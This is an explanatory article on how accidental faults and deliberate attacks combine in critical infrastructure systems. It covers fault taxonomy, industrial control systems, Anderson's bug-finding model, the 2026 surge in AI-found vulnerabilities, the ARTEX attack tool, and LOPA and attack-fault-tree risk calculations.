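# How accidental faults and deliberate attacks combine in critical computer systems

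## What is the difference between an accident and an attack in a computer system?

Critical computer systems are those that run power grids, waterworks, chemical plants, air traffic control and the cloud services on which other organisations depend. They can fail by accident, when a part wears out or somebody makes a mistake, or because someone attacks them. The resulting errors can look the same from inside the machine. For example, a cosmic ray that strikes a memory chip can flip a stored 0 to a 1. A person who heats the chip with a hairdryer can also corrupt its data, and may do so on purpose, because corrupted memory can let a program past the computer's security checks.

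### From fault to failure

The hairdryer example comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which sets out a common vocabulary for accidents and attacks. Its definitions start from the service a system delivers, meaning the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A *failure* is the event in which that service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is what an investigator judges or supposes to have caused the error.

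*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates the chain from fault to error to failure with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Suppose one input is connected to ground and so always reads 0. Engineers call this fault latent or dormant as long as the correct output is 0, because the gate still gives the right answer and nobody notices. When both inputs should be 1, the gate outputs 0 instead of 1, and that wrong value is the error. If the system then makes a wrong decision because of the error, the system has failed.

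Many errors never cause a failure. The system may overwrite the bad value before anything reads it, or a redundant part may supply the right one. But a failure in one component can also start the same sequence in another. *A Survey on Resilience in the IoT* (2021) explains that if component B needs correct results from component A, then A's failure is a fault for B. When each failed part overloads the next or gives it wrong results, the system has a cascading failure.

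Attacks fit into this scheme as one class of fault among others. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria, and the presence or absence of malice is only one of them. Others are whether the fault arises in development or in use, whether it lies inside or outside the system, and whether nature or a person produced it. Eight two-way criteria would allow 256 combinations, of which they identify 31 as likely. Four faults show how the sorting works:

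| Fault | When it arises | Where it lies | Who or what causes it | Medium | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cosmic ray flips a bit | In use | Outside | Nature | Hardware | No |
| Somebody heats the memory to get past security | In use | Outside | A person | Hardware | Yes |
| A programmer forgets to check how much data a program accepts | In development | Inside | A person | Software | No |
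| An intruder sends too much data to that program to gain access | In use | Outside | A person | Software | Yes |

In the last two rows, the programmer's oversight is a vulnerability, a fault that an attacker can use, and the intruder's method of using it is an exploit. An outside fault usually needs some weakness inside the system before it can do harm. Avižienis and colleagues point out that this is also true of natural faults, since radiation "exploits" missing shielding much as an intruder exploits missing checks. A typical attack therefore combines two faults, and only one of them has to be hostile. The inside weakness can be hostile too, as when a developer plants a hidden way in, and sometimes it is a known compromise that somebody accepted to save money or make the system easier to use.

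An accident differs from an attack in the objective of the person involved, which is separate from whether that person acted deliberately. An operator who knowingly breaks a procedure to get a plant through an unforeseen situation, without realising what damage may follow, has introduced a deliberate fault but has not attacked anything. Not every mistake made without malice is a mere accident, however. The 2004 taxonomy has a separate class for faults that come from incompetence. According to the paper that introduced it, a board of inquiry or a court will often have to decide whether a given fault belongs in that class.

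Not every engineer uses the three words this way. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) contrasts Ross Anderson, a security engineer who used the same chain, with Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who treats every failure as a fault but not every fault as a failure. In her usage, a power cut can be a fault in the computer that loses power and a failure in the grid that should have supplied it. The 2004 chain is more useful for combined accidents and attacks because it describes both with the same sequence.

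### Two professions

Safety engineers deal with accidental harm, while security engineers deal with harm that someone intends. The two fields developed around different problems. In 1961, engineers at Bell Labs studying a ballistic missile introduced the fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would produce a disaster. The security counterpart, the attack tree, dates only from 1991, according to Stoelinga, Kolb and colleagues in *The marriage between safety and cybersecurity*. Security specialists had meanwhile concentrated on confidentiality, or who could read what, and gave less attention to whether a system stayed available and unaltered.

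In industrial plants, the two groups long had little reason to meet. According to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US standards agency, early control systems were isolated from other networks and ran their own protocols on specialised hardware. Outsiders had few ways to reach them. That changed when plant owners adopted ordinary computers and network protocols and connected their control systems to office networks. Safety and security still have separate standards. IEC 61511 covers the systems that shut down a dangerous process, and IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial control systems.

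Stoelinga and colleagues find that safety and security engineers start from opposite assumptions on three points. The most obvious is intent. A pump breaks when it wears out, regardless of the consequences, whereas an attacker can wait until the consequences would be worst. The second is time. A safety engineer can often settle on a solution when designing the system, but a security engineer has to keep responding to newly found vulnerabilities. The third is evidence. Records of past breakdowns help to predict future ones, while records of past attacks become much less useful as attackers change targets and methods.

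These assumptions matter in practice, perhaps most clearly for redundancy. Suppose a plant has two identical controllers that break down independently, and each is out of order one thousandth of the time. Both will then be out together only one millionth of the time. But an attacker who has found a vulnerability in one controller can use the same exploit on the other, so the calculation no longer holds. NIST accordingly warns that even extensive redundancy may not be enough to defend against a malicious attack. A design mistake shared by both controllers would also invalidate the calculation, even without an attacker. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and it is one reason to doubt that the professions can safely work separately.

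Dependability and security researchers have moved towards each other's fields. Dependability researchers, who study how far people can justifiably trust a system to do its job, realized that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem, and security researchers began to address availability and integrity. NIST now lists hostile governments, disgruntled employees, natural disasters and human error together as threats. The aims of the two fields can still conflict. Stoelinga and colleagues give the example of a locked front door, which keeps a burglar out but traps the owner in a fire.

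### Inside an industrial control system

An industrial control system consists of the computers that measure and control a physical process. For example, the pressure in a tank may have to stay near a chosen value, called the set point. A sensor measures the pressure and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that switches pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the set point and commands a valve to open or close. The sensor then measures the result and the loop repeats, in some processes within milliseconds. Operators monitor the process on a screen called the human-machine interface, where they can also change the set point. When the equipment is far apart, as in a pipeline or a power grid, a control centre collects readings from the remote sites and sends commands back.

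Many hazardous plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller with its own sensors and valves whose only task is to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. If the pressure in the tank passes a fixed limit, this system acts whether or not the ordinary PLC is working. Its value depends on this independence, and engineers used to keep it physically separate from the rest of the control system, with no network connection between them. NIST notes that some newer designs let the two communicate so that the safety system can pass information to the ordinary controls. This is convenient, but a fault or an intruder might also spread through the connection.

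Operators need to see and control the process, and they can lose either ability. *Loss of view* means that they can no longer see the true state of the system. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, reserves the term for a lasting loss that someone must fix on site, for instance by a restart or by manual operation. The process itself may continue undisturbed, according to MITRE's *Loss of View* (2020). Loss of view includes false readings as well as blank screens. False readings may be more dangerous, because operators who see a normal pressure on the screen have no reason to check the tank.

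*Loss of control* means that operators can no longer make the system follow their commands, including a command to stop safely. MITRE's *Loss of Control* (2020) defines it as a condition that continues after the interference that caused it has ended. In what MITRE calls a denial of view, the display recovers once the interference stops. A denial of control, which keeps operators from using the controls, is also temporary. MITRE's *Denial of Control* (2020) includes a 2017 incident in Dallas in which emergency staff could not switch off false siren alarms from their headquarters.

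Operators often lose view and control of equipment together. In 2026 attackers changed the passwords on controllers that several US water utilities had left reachable from the internet, so operators could no longer monitor or command equipment such as water towers and sewage pumping stations. MITRE records only what attackers do, but a broken radio link or a mistyped password could shut an operator out just as effectively.

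### How small faults become large ones

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will happen in systems with two properties, however carefully people run them. The first is complex interaction, which means that the parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see, so two minor failures can combine into something nobody foresaw. The second is tight coupling, which means that each step follows the last so closely, and with so little slack, that nobody can step in before the trouble spreads. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because the system makes them inevitable, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices can make the problem worse by adding more interactions. Other researchers have responded by pointing to organisations, such as air traffic control, that run risky systems for long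 periods without catastrophe. Perrow later extended his argument to software architecture. His theory concerns accidents, but its reasoning does not depend on how the first failure came about. An attacker who breaks one part of a complex, tightly coupled system may set off a sequence of failures that neither the attacker nor the operators understand.

NIST describes a cascading failure in a power grid. A disruption of the microwave links that carry the grid's control signals leaves operators without monitoring and control. As a result, a large generating unit goes offline and a substation loses power. The imbalance spreads into a blackout over a large area, which may affect refineries, pipelines and water treatment. Either a storm or a saboteur could disrupt the links, and the later steps would be the same in both cases.

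Avižienis and colleagues call a failure catastrophic when the harm it causes is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service, or so great that the two cannot be compared. That definition suits the designer of a single system, but it would include the crash of one aircraft. A narrower definition is more useful for studying what accidents and attacks can do to a whole society's infrastructure. Under this definition, catastrophic harm is large, spreads across many users or sites, and cannot be quickly reversed by anyone. A regional blackout that engineers repair within the hour, with no lasting harm, does not qualify because it is quickly reversed. A blackout that destroys equipment across the region, leaving people without power or clean water for months while they wait for replacements, meets all three conditions.

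Accidental and hostile causes can combine in several ways. A mistake can give an attacker access, as the programmer's missing check does. An attacker can make a safety layer fail, so that nothing stops an ordinary malfunction weeks later. Malicious code can itself contain mistakes, so it may spread further or break more than its writers intended. Finally, a defence can cause an accident. NIST cautions that office security practices may disrupt the availability and timing of plant equipment if engineers apply them indiscriminately, and Stoelinga and colleagues give a medical example, in which the password that protects a patient's data gets in the way during an emergency.

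## How does an ordinary mistake become a way in for an attacker?

A programmer may forget to check how much data a program accepts, and the mistake may never matter. Suppose the program reserves enough memory for a message of a certain length. If a longer message arrives, the surplus spills into neighbouring memory and overwrites whatever the program kept there. Usually the program crashes. But the neighbouring memory may hold the information that determines what the program does next, and an attacker can write a message, called an exploit, whose surplus replaces that information with their own instructions.

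A fault like this can stay latent for years because ordinary messages fit, so ordinary users seldom trigger it. Microsoft fixed one in its email program, Outlook, in October 2026. *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports a warning from the security company Automox that a crafted email could cause the overflow as soon as Outlook showed it in the preview pane, before the recipient had opened it or clicked on anything. An email is unlikely to be malformed in just the right way by accident, but an attacker can make one on purpose and send it to thousands of people.

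A wrong setting can have the same effect, often in combination with a coding mistake. RMM+ is an add-on for ScreenConnect, a program that support staff use to control customers' computers remotely. The add-on lets other software send commands without a technician logging in, if that software presents an access key. Two versions of RMM+ accepted a blank key if an administrator had never set one. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* (2026), a blog post from a competing vendor, reports that on 11 November 2026 the security firm Huntress saw attackers install their own remote-access software on at least 288 machines in 48 organisations. The attackers reached about a third of the machines in the first ten minutes. Huntress linked the attack to RMM+.

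One person wrote code that treated a missing key as valid, and another left the key unset. Either mistake would have been harmless alone. Most of the RMM+ installations that Huntress found were legitimate, and administrators had typically added them for a project and then left them in place.

### Anderson's calculation

Defenders look for these mistakes too, often with far more people and money than any attacker has. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson used a short calculation to argue that this advantage may not help them much.

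He supposes that a product as large as Windows 2000 contains 1 million bugs, each of which would take an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, an attacker working for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of experts and reports from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

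With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one in a year. The ten million hours Anderson gives Brian in the same year should yield about 10,000 bugs, or 1 per cent of the total, so Brian has only about a 1 per cent chance of having found Paddy's bug. Anderson instead writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10 per cent chance, which would be right for 100 million hours. The error does not weaken the argument, because the corrected figure is worse for Brian.

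Anderson adds that Brian will have found the bug after ten years, but by then Paddy will have found nine more. This overstates Brian's chances. Even at the printed rate of 10 per cent a year, after a decade he would have about a 65 per cent chance of having found any given one of Paddy's ten bugs, and little more than a 1 per cent chance of having found all ten.

Paddy, the attacker, has the advantage because he can use any bug, while Brian, the defender, has to find the particular one that Paddy has. Brian can find ten thousand times as many bugs as Paddy and still miss 99 per cent of the bugs in the system. For an even chance of finding Paddy's single bug within the year, he would need about 690 million hours of testing, nearly 700,000 times Paddy's effort.

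Anderson considered three ways out for the defender. The first is that perhaps only 1 per cent of the bugs affect security. Paddy would then need about 100 volunteers, or would have to trade information with other attackers, but he would still need far less effort than Brian. The second is that many bugs may be of one type. If half were overflows like the one described above, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) might remove them all at once. The third is for designers to make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find every bug in it. Anderson doubted vendors would do this soon, because it would make applications harder to write and vendors depend on the goodwill of application developers.

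### Do attackers and defenders find the same bugs?

The calculation assumes that every bug is equally hard to find and that Paddy and Brian search independently. Critics can reply that some bugs are much easier to find than others, so both sides will tend to find those first. Bugs are correlated in a number of real systems.

A small change to Anderson's numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the product also contains 100 easy bugs, each of which takes an average of 100,000 hours of testing to find. Together they turn up as often as the million hard ones, so Paddy now finds about one easy bug and one hard bug in a year. Brian, with his ten million hours, will almost certainly have found every easy bug, which raises his chance of knowing a bug that Paddy has found from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent. But he has probably missed Paddy's hard bug. Many of an attacker's discoveries are useless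 because the defender has found the same bugs, yet an attacker who keeps looking can still find one that the defender has missed.

A flaw in the Windows Shell, the part of Windows that handles files and folders on screen, may be a real case of overlap between what attackers and defenders find. Attackers were already exploiting it when Microsoft issued a fix in October 2026. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft credited the discovery to two researchers at Fujitsu and to Benoit Sevens, who used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Attackers and several defenders knew of the same bug out of the thousands in Windows. This is weak evidence for the critics, because the defenders may have found the flaw by studying an attack.

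AI could increase the overlap between the bugs that attackers and vendors find. If both run similar models over the same program, they may well find similar bugs. The number of bugs each side finds would then matter less, and it would matter much more who searches first and how soon the vendor's fix reaches the people who need it.

### What AI changed in 2026

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten professionals, six existing AI agents and the researchers' own new system, ARTEMIS, could find weaknesses in a working university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions of it cost $18 an hour, against $60 for a professional tester. The agents raised more false alarms than the people, so somebody still had to check their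 findings. Even so, the study suggests that the hours of competent searching on which Anderson's calculation depends have become much cheaper.

Microsoft's monthly security updates show the effect. The counts below are from BleepingComputer, a technology news site, as reported in ITHome's *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞，刷新历年同月修复数纪录* (2026).

| Month | Flaws fixed in 2025 | Flaws fixed in 2026 |
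|---|---|---|
| May | 78 | 137 |
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

News reports often compare October 2025 with October 2026, a rise from about 170 fixes to about 1,400. This understates the change, because October 2025 was a record month at the time, as Sophos' *October Patch Tuesday beats January ’25 record* (2025) noted. From November 2025 to November 2026, the number rose almost twentyfold. Counts also vary with the method. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,093 fixes for November 2026. BleepingComputer's figure is 142 higher, exactly the number of flaws in Microsoft's Edge browser that it included.

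Microsoft attributes much of the rise to AI. In May, its *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) told customers to expect releases to "continue trending larger for some time". According to The Record, Tom Gallagher, who runs engineering at Microsoft's security response centre, wrote that the company's engineers and outside researchers were both using AI to examine software more often than had been practical a few years earlier. Microsoft's scanner, MDASH, combines several AI models with more than a hundred specialised agents. According to ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026), these agents look for suspicious code, investigate it and then try to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw.

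It is harder to say how much of the increase is due to AI. Techzine (2026) reported that MDASH helped find only sixteen of the flaws Microsoft fixed in May, although the large increases came later. Microsoft also says that the number of flaws people report to it had been rising for several years. And it has a commercial reason to praise the scanner, which it plans to offer to customers. But other companies have seen similar increases. Google's updates in June 2026 contained more than 900 security fixes, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches a Record 570 Security Flaws* (2026).

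Most of these bugs existed before anyone looked for them with AI, and an attacker could have found them too, so a larger number of fixes does not mean that the software has become worse.

### Who benefits first?

The table below applies Anderson's model to the case where AI makes testing cheaper for everyone. It uses his assumptions and the corrected figure of 1 per cent, and multiplies Paddy's and Brian's hours by the same factor. It also assumes that Brian repairs every bug as soon as he finds it.

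| Hours multiplied by | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Brian's chance of having found any one of them | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | over 99.99% | fewer than 1 |

The attacker, Paddy, gains at first because he finds more bugs while the defender has still searched only a small part of the product. The defender gains the advantage once he has found nearly everything, but Paddy ends up worse off than he started only when the factor passes about 650. The exact numbers mean little, since nobody knows how many bugs Windows contains. But the example shows that an equal improvement on both sides can help one more than the other, and that it may help the attacker during the transition even if it helps the defender in the end.

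Vendors can shorten this period if they search for flaws before attackers do. They have the source code and can scan a program before releasing it. Microsoft argued in July 2026 that automation also shortens the review of each suspected flaw, which leaves attackers less time to exploit it. If Microsoft is running out of bugs to find, its monthly counts should eventually fall even though it keeps searching. The dip from October to November is too small and too recent to show that this has begun.

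As far as anyone knows, attackers have so far used very few of the newly found flaws. By November 2026, software makers and researchers had catalogued about 95,000 vulnerabilities that year, according to Krebs on Security, but the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had added only 217 to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop (2026) that AI "is creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles". The low number is only partly reassuring, because CISA can list only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and a flaw that Paddy alone knows about would not be on the list. The number would also be low if vendors were fixing dangerous flaws in time.

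Finding a bug does not protect anybody until users install the patch, and Anderson's model leaves out the difficulty of doing this. Companies often test updates first to check that they do not disrupt other software, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes how the larger releases strain the staff who do this. In a survey by the security company Socura, 22 per cent of UK security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked a holiday to avoid Microsoft's monthly release day. Anderson had foreseen something similar in 2001, joking that Microsoft would start to ignore Brian because he sent in so many bug reports.

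CISA gave US federal agencies three days to deal with the exploited Windows Shell flaw (Cybernews, *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total*, 2026). Elsewhere, the ratings company Moody's found, exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch (cited in Infosecurity Magazine, *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws*, 2026). During those months a published fix can help attackers, who may use AI to analyse the known flaw and build an exploit for it. Patching faster has its own risks, and several organisations traced outages in November 2026 to upgrades that went wrong (Entrepreneur, *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*).

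### ARTEX and the neglected system

Attackers can also use AI to look for mistakes that defenders already know how to correct. ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weak points. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026. Users connect it to AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and a group of AI agents then plans and carries out an intrusion with little human help.

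On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against targets that included banks, governments, hospitals and energy companies. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that some of them went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, meaning an administrator's powers, in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026) describes these as the fastest cases, not the average. The developer withdrew the program on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but others still distribute copies.

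By early November, Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 1,600 ARTEX consoles open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). A console is the screen from which a user directs the agents. The count is a poor measure of crime because it could overstate or understate criminal use. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) points out that nobody has established how many of these consoles belonged to criminals, while the FBI believes that more are installed on private systems, which a scan cannot reach.

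The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, staff tools and old services that nobody has switched off. In South Korea, attackers used it to steal the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions that lacked basic protections such as a second login step. Anderson's figure of a billion hours is not relevant to victims like these, because an attacker who can check thousands of systems for common mistakes does not need a bug that nobody else has found.

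The largest campaign in the FBI notice depended on permissions that customers had already granted. ConnectWise Cloud Backup copies the email and files that organisations keep in Microsoft 365, so it needs broad access to each customer's tenant, the customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. In October 2026 attackers obtained a credential that the backup service used to identify itself, and ConnectWise has not explained how, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). The credential let them sign in to customers' tenants as the backup service. The same group had also tried to guess passwords, and all of its more than 151,000 attempts failed, as Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports.

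CISA had described this kind of weakness seventeen months earlier, after an attack on another company's backup service for Microsoft 365. It warned in *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) that attackers might be targeting many cloud applications with default settings and elevated permissions.

Reports differ on how many ConnectWise customers the attackers reached. In Infosecurity Magazine's account of the FBI notice, the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants. But Microsoft wrote that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in" to that many, and that most of its targeting failed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that also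 refers to "attempted authentication". The figure of 2,250 is therefore best read as the number of tenants the attackers tried to sign in to.

By 19 October, Huntress had found sign-in activity from the attackers' address in almost 1,000 tenants, and the attackers had signed in successfully to over 300 of them, according to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*. The true total may be higher because Huntress does not monitor every ConnectWise customer. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in does not prove that anyone read or took data. It blames a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, and ConnectWise has said that the evidence appears to support this.

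### Controllers open to the internet

Even if a programmable logic controller (PLC) has no bugs, a plant owner can give an attacker a way in by connecting it to the internet with a weak password or none. On 27 July 2026, water utilities in at least seven US states began to report incidents involving their PLCs. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency then announced that "malicious cyber actors" had attacked these controllers and sometimes degraded water operations. The Georgia Sun reports that the attacks caused flooding and loss of water pressure. Low pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) puts the number of utilities at more than thirty.

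The FBI advised operators to put their PLCs behind firewalls, use strong passwords and restrict who could reach them. Operators can make these changes to settings without waiting for a vendor patch. Such mistakes are also easy for defenders to find. Researchers at Georgia Tech told an Atlanta television station that they had identified thousands of PLCs with vulnerable settings and had alerted 7,000 institutions. Someone at each institution still had to read the warning and change the settings, and an attacker could run the same search in the meantime.

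Investigators know more about what happened to the controllers than about who was responsible. The FBI and the EPA did not name an attacker. CISA had warned on 22 July of "ongoing Iranian-affiliated cyber targeting" of industrial equipment connected to the internet, including PLCs, and news reports soon linked the warning to the incidents. The bulletin shows that CISA believed an Iranian-affiliated campaign of this type was already under way, but it came five days before the utilities began to report incidents and does not establish who carried out the later attacks. Not every failure that week was known to be an attack. The water authority in Clayton County, Georgia, was still investigating whether an attacker had any part in its outage of 27 July.

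In the same month, a cyber incident put a small British power generator out of operation for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply. Michael Shanks, the UK energy minister, confirmed the incident but did not name the site. Unnamed sources suggested to *The Telegraph* that Iranian hackers were responsible, Help Net Security reports. The cause has not been published, so it is not known whether the attackers used a coding mistake, a wrong setting or a stolen password.

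## How is risk calculated when failures may be deliberate?

Engineers who design a chemical plant must show that a serious accident will be acceptably rare, usually by multiplying probabilities. For example, a reaction in a vessel may sometimes drive the pressure too high. Three protective layers can prevent a burst. The ordinary controller opens a vent. If it fails, an alarm sounds and an operator cuts off the feed. If that fails too, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down.

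A demand is an occasion when the pressure rises and the layers have to act. Suppose there is one demand a year and each layer fails on one demand in 100. (All the figures for this vessel are illustrative.) If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three fail on the same demand is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, so the vessel should burst about once in a million years.

Process engineers call this method layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. According to Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi's *Cyber LOPA* (2020), its simple arithmetic is probably one of the main reasons industry adopted it so widely. But the result is valid only if the layers fail independently.

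Now suppose that engineers configure all three layers from one shared workstation. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody attacks the plant, and one attack in ten disables all three layers through the workstation and drives up the pressure. The chance of a burst from this cause is 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times the accidental risk. Making the layers more reliable would hardly reduce the total risk. If each failed only once in 1,000 demands, the accidental risk would fall to 1 in a billion, but the total would still be about 1 in 10,000.

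An accidental common-cause failure could make the vessel just as dangerous, for example if calibrating all three pressure sensors with the same faulty instrument disabled every layer on one demand in 10,000. But an attacker looks for whatever the layers share, whereas the likelihood of a faulty instrument does not depend on how much harm it would do. In 2017, attackers reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant with the Triton malware.

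### An attacker who waits

Separating the safety system from the workstation would help, but perhaps less than the plant's owner expects. An intruder at the workstation could then disable only the first two layers. Suppose that the safety system is out of service for testing or repair on 1 per cent of days, independently from one day to the next. An intruder who strikes on a random day has a 1 per cent chance of finding it out of service. An intruder who can see its status and is willing to wait 100 days has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one opportunity, because the chance that the system works on every one of those days is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

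This calculation keeps the earlier assumption that an attack succeeds at the workstation in one year out of 10,000. With the safety system separated, an intruder who strikes at random causes a burst about once in a million years, and a patient one about once in 16,000 years. Separation therefore cuts the risk from the random intruder by a factor of 100, but the risk from the patient one by less than half.

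The safety system is available 99 per cent of the time in both cases. That average is the right figure for accidents, because the pressure does not rise in response to the maintenance schedule. It misleads when an opponent chooses the day. What matters then is the chance of a gap at any time during the wait, which depends on how the outages are spread. If the system instead went out of service for ten days at a stretch, about once in 1,000 days, its average availability would be the same, but an intruder who waited 100 days would have only about a 10 per cent chance of meeting an outage. (A long outage would also give the lucky intruder more time to use it.)

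An intruder who waits may be discovered. With the original one-day outages, a 2 per cent chance of discovery each day would cut the chance of a successful wait from 63 per cent to about 32 per cent. Monitoring the workstation therefore reduces the risk of a burst even though it doesn't make any protective layer more reliable.

### The vessel as an attack-fault tree

An attack-fault tree puts the accidental and hostile routes to a disaster in one diagram. The disaster stands at the top. Below it are gates: an AND gate needs everything beneath it to happen, and an OR gate needs only one thing. In words, the vessel's tree looks like this:

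- **The vessel bursts** if any one of these happens (OR):
  - *Accident*: the pressure rises AND the controller fails AND the operator's response fails AND the safety system fails.
  - *Attack*: an intruder gains control of the workstation AND disables all three layers and raises the pressure.
  - *Attack on a faulty system*: an intruder gains control of the workstation AND disables the first two layers and raises the pressure AND the safety system goes out of service while the intruder waits.

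The intruder can gain control of the workstation by stealing an engineer's password OR by bribing a contractor. Each step has a chance of success, a cost and a duration:

| Attack step | Chance of success | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal an engineer's password | 20% | $10,000 | 30 days |
| Bribe a contractor | 10% | $50,000 | 5 days |
| Disable all three layers and raise the pressure | 50% | $40,000 | 60 days |

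At an AND gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities (if the steps are independent) and adds the costs. The analyst also adds the times if the attacker takes the steps one after another. At an OR gate, the attacker has a choice, so the analyst takes the highest probability, the lowest cost or the shortest time. The best chance of success is 20 per cent times 50 per cent, or the one in ten used above. The cheapest attack costs $50,000 and the quickest takes 65 days.

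The cheapest attack costs $50,000 but takes 90 days, and the quickest takes 65 days but costs $90,000. An analyst who reported "$50,000 and 65 days" would be describing an attack that nobody can carry out. Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues explain in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (2021) that attack-fault trees can show such trade-offs, for instance the likelihood of a successful attack within a given budget. The trees also have gates for events that must happen in a particular order, which an analyst needs to model an intruder who breaks in first and then waits.

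OR gates work differently for accidents because two parts can break independently. The chance that at least one breaks is p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. Applying this formula to the password and the bribe would raise the calculated chance of reaching the workstation from 20 to 28 per cent, and the chance of a successful attack from 10 to 14 per cent. Stoelinga and colleagues examined six methods that combine the two kinds of tree and found that none of the analysis methods for them included this distinction. However, the attacker's rule assumes a single attempt. An intruder who fails to steal a password may then try a bribe, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of reaching the workstation is indeed 28 per cent.

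The shared workstation can also lead the analyst to underestimate the risk. Suppose the analyst draws the tree layer by layer, so that each layer fails either by itself or because an intruder controls the workstation. The workstation then appears three times. Someone who works up the tree and multiplies at each gate will count the break-in three times and get 20 per cent cubed, or 0.8 per cent, for an event whose real probability is 20 per cent, and so miss the weakness that the tree should reveal.

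Calculated attack times can be wrong in the same way. Stoelinga and colleagues give an example in which one attack step, taking two time units, satisfies both halves of an AND gate. The simple method counts the step twice and gives a total of four instead of two. They avoid this by converting the tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on whether each basic event occurs. This usually works well, but the diagram can become exponentially larger than the tree, and no known method is fast for every tree with shared parts.

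### What LOPA misses when it ignores attacks

Tantawy and colleagues extended LOPA to include attacks and called the result CLOPA. They tried it on a simulated chemical reactor connected to a full industrial control system at Qatar University. The hazard was an overflow that could kill two or more people, and the target was no more than one such overflow in a million years.

Without a safety system, the reactor misses this target. The ordinary controller fails about once in ten years, a dike around the tank fails to contain the spill one time in 100, and the operators fail to step in one time in ten. Together these give one overflow in 10,000 years, which is 100 times the target rate. Other causes, such as valves left in the wrong position, bring the total to 113 times the target rate. By the usual calculation, the plant therefore needs a safety system that cuts the risk 113-fold by failing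 on no more than one demand in 113.

The reactor's controller and safety system have separate sensors and valves, as the industry standard recommends, but they exchange data over the control network. An attacker can therefore reach the safety system in two ways, either directly or by taking over the controller and crossing the link. The second way may be easier because the safety system trusts the controller. Tantawy and colleagues chose a design in which a direct attack succeeds with a probability of 0.3 per cent and an attacker who already holds the controller gets across with a probability of 4.3 per cent. The safety system then has to cut the risk 500-fold. (The paper gives the difference from the usual method as 378, but 500 minus 113 is 387.)

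The requirement rises this much because attacks on the safety system use up about 77 per cent of the risk that the target allows. Only 23 per cent is left for ordinary breakdowns, so the equipment has to be far more reliable. If a direct attack succeeded more than about one time in 150, the risk from attacks alone would exceed the target, however reliable the equipment was.

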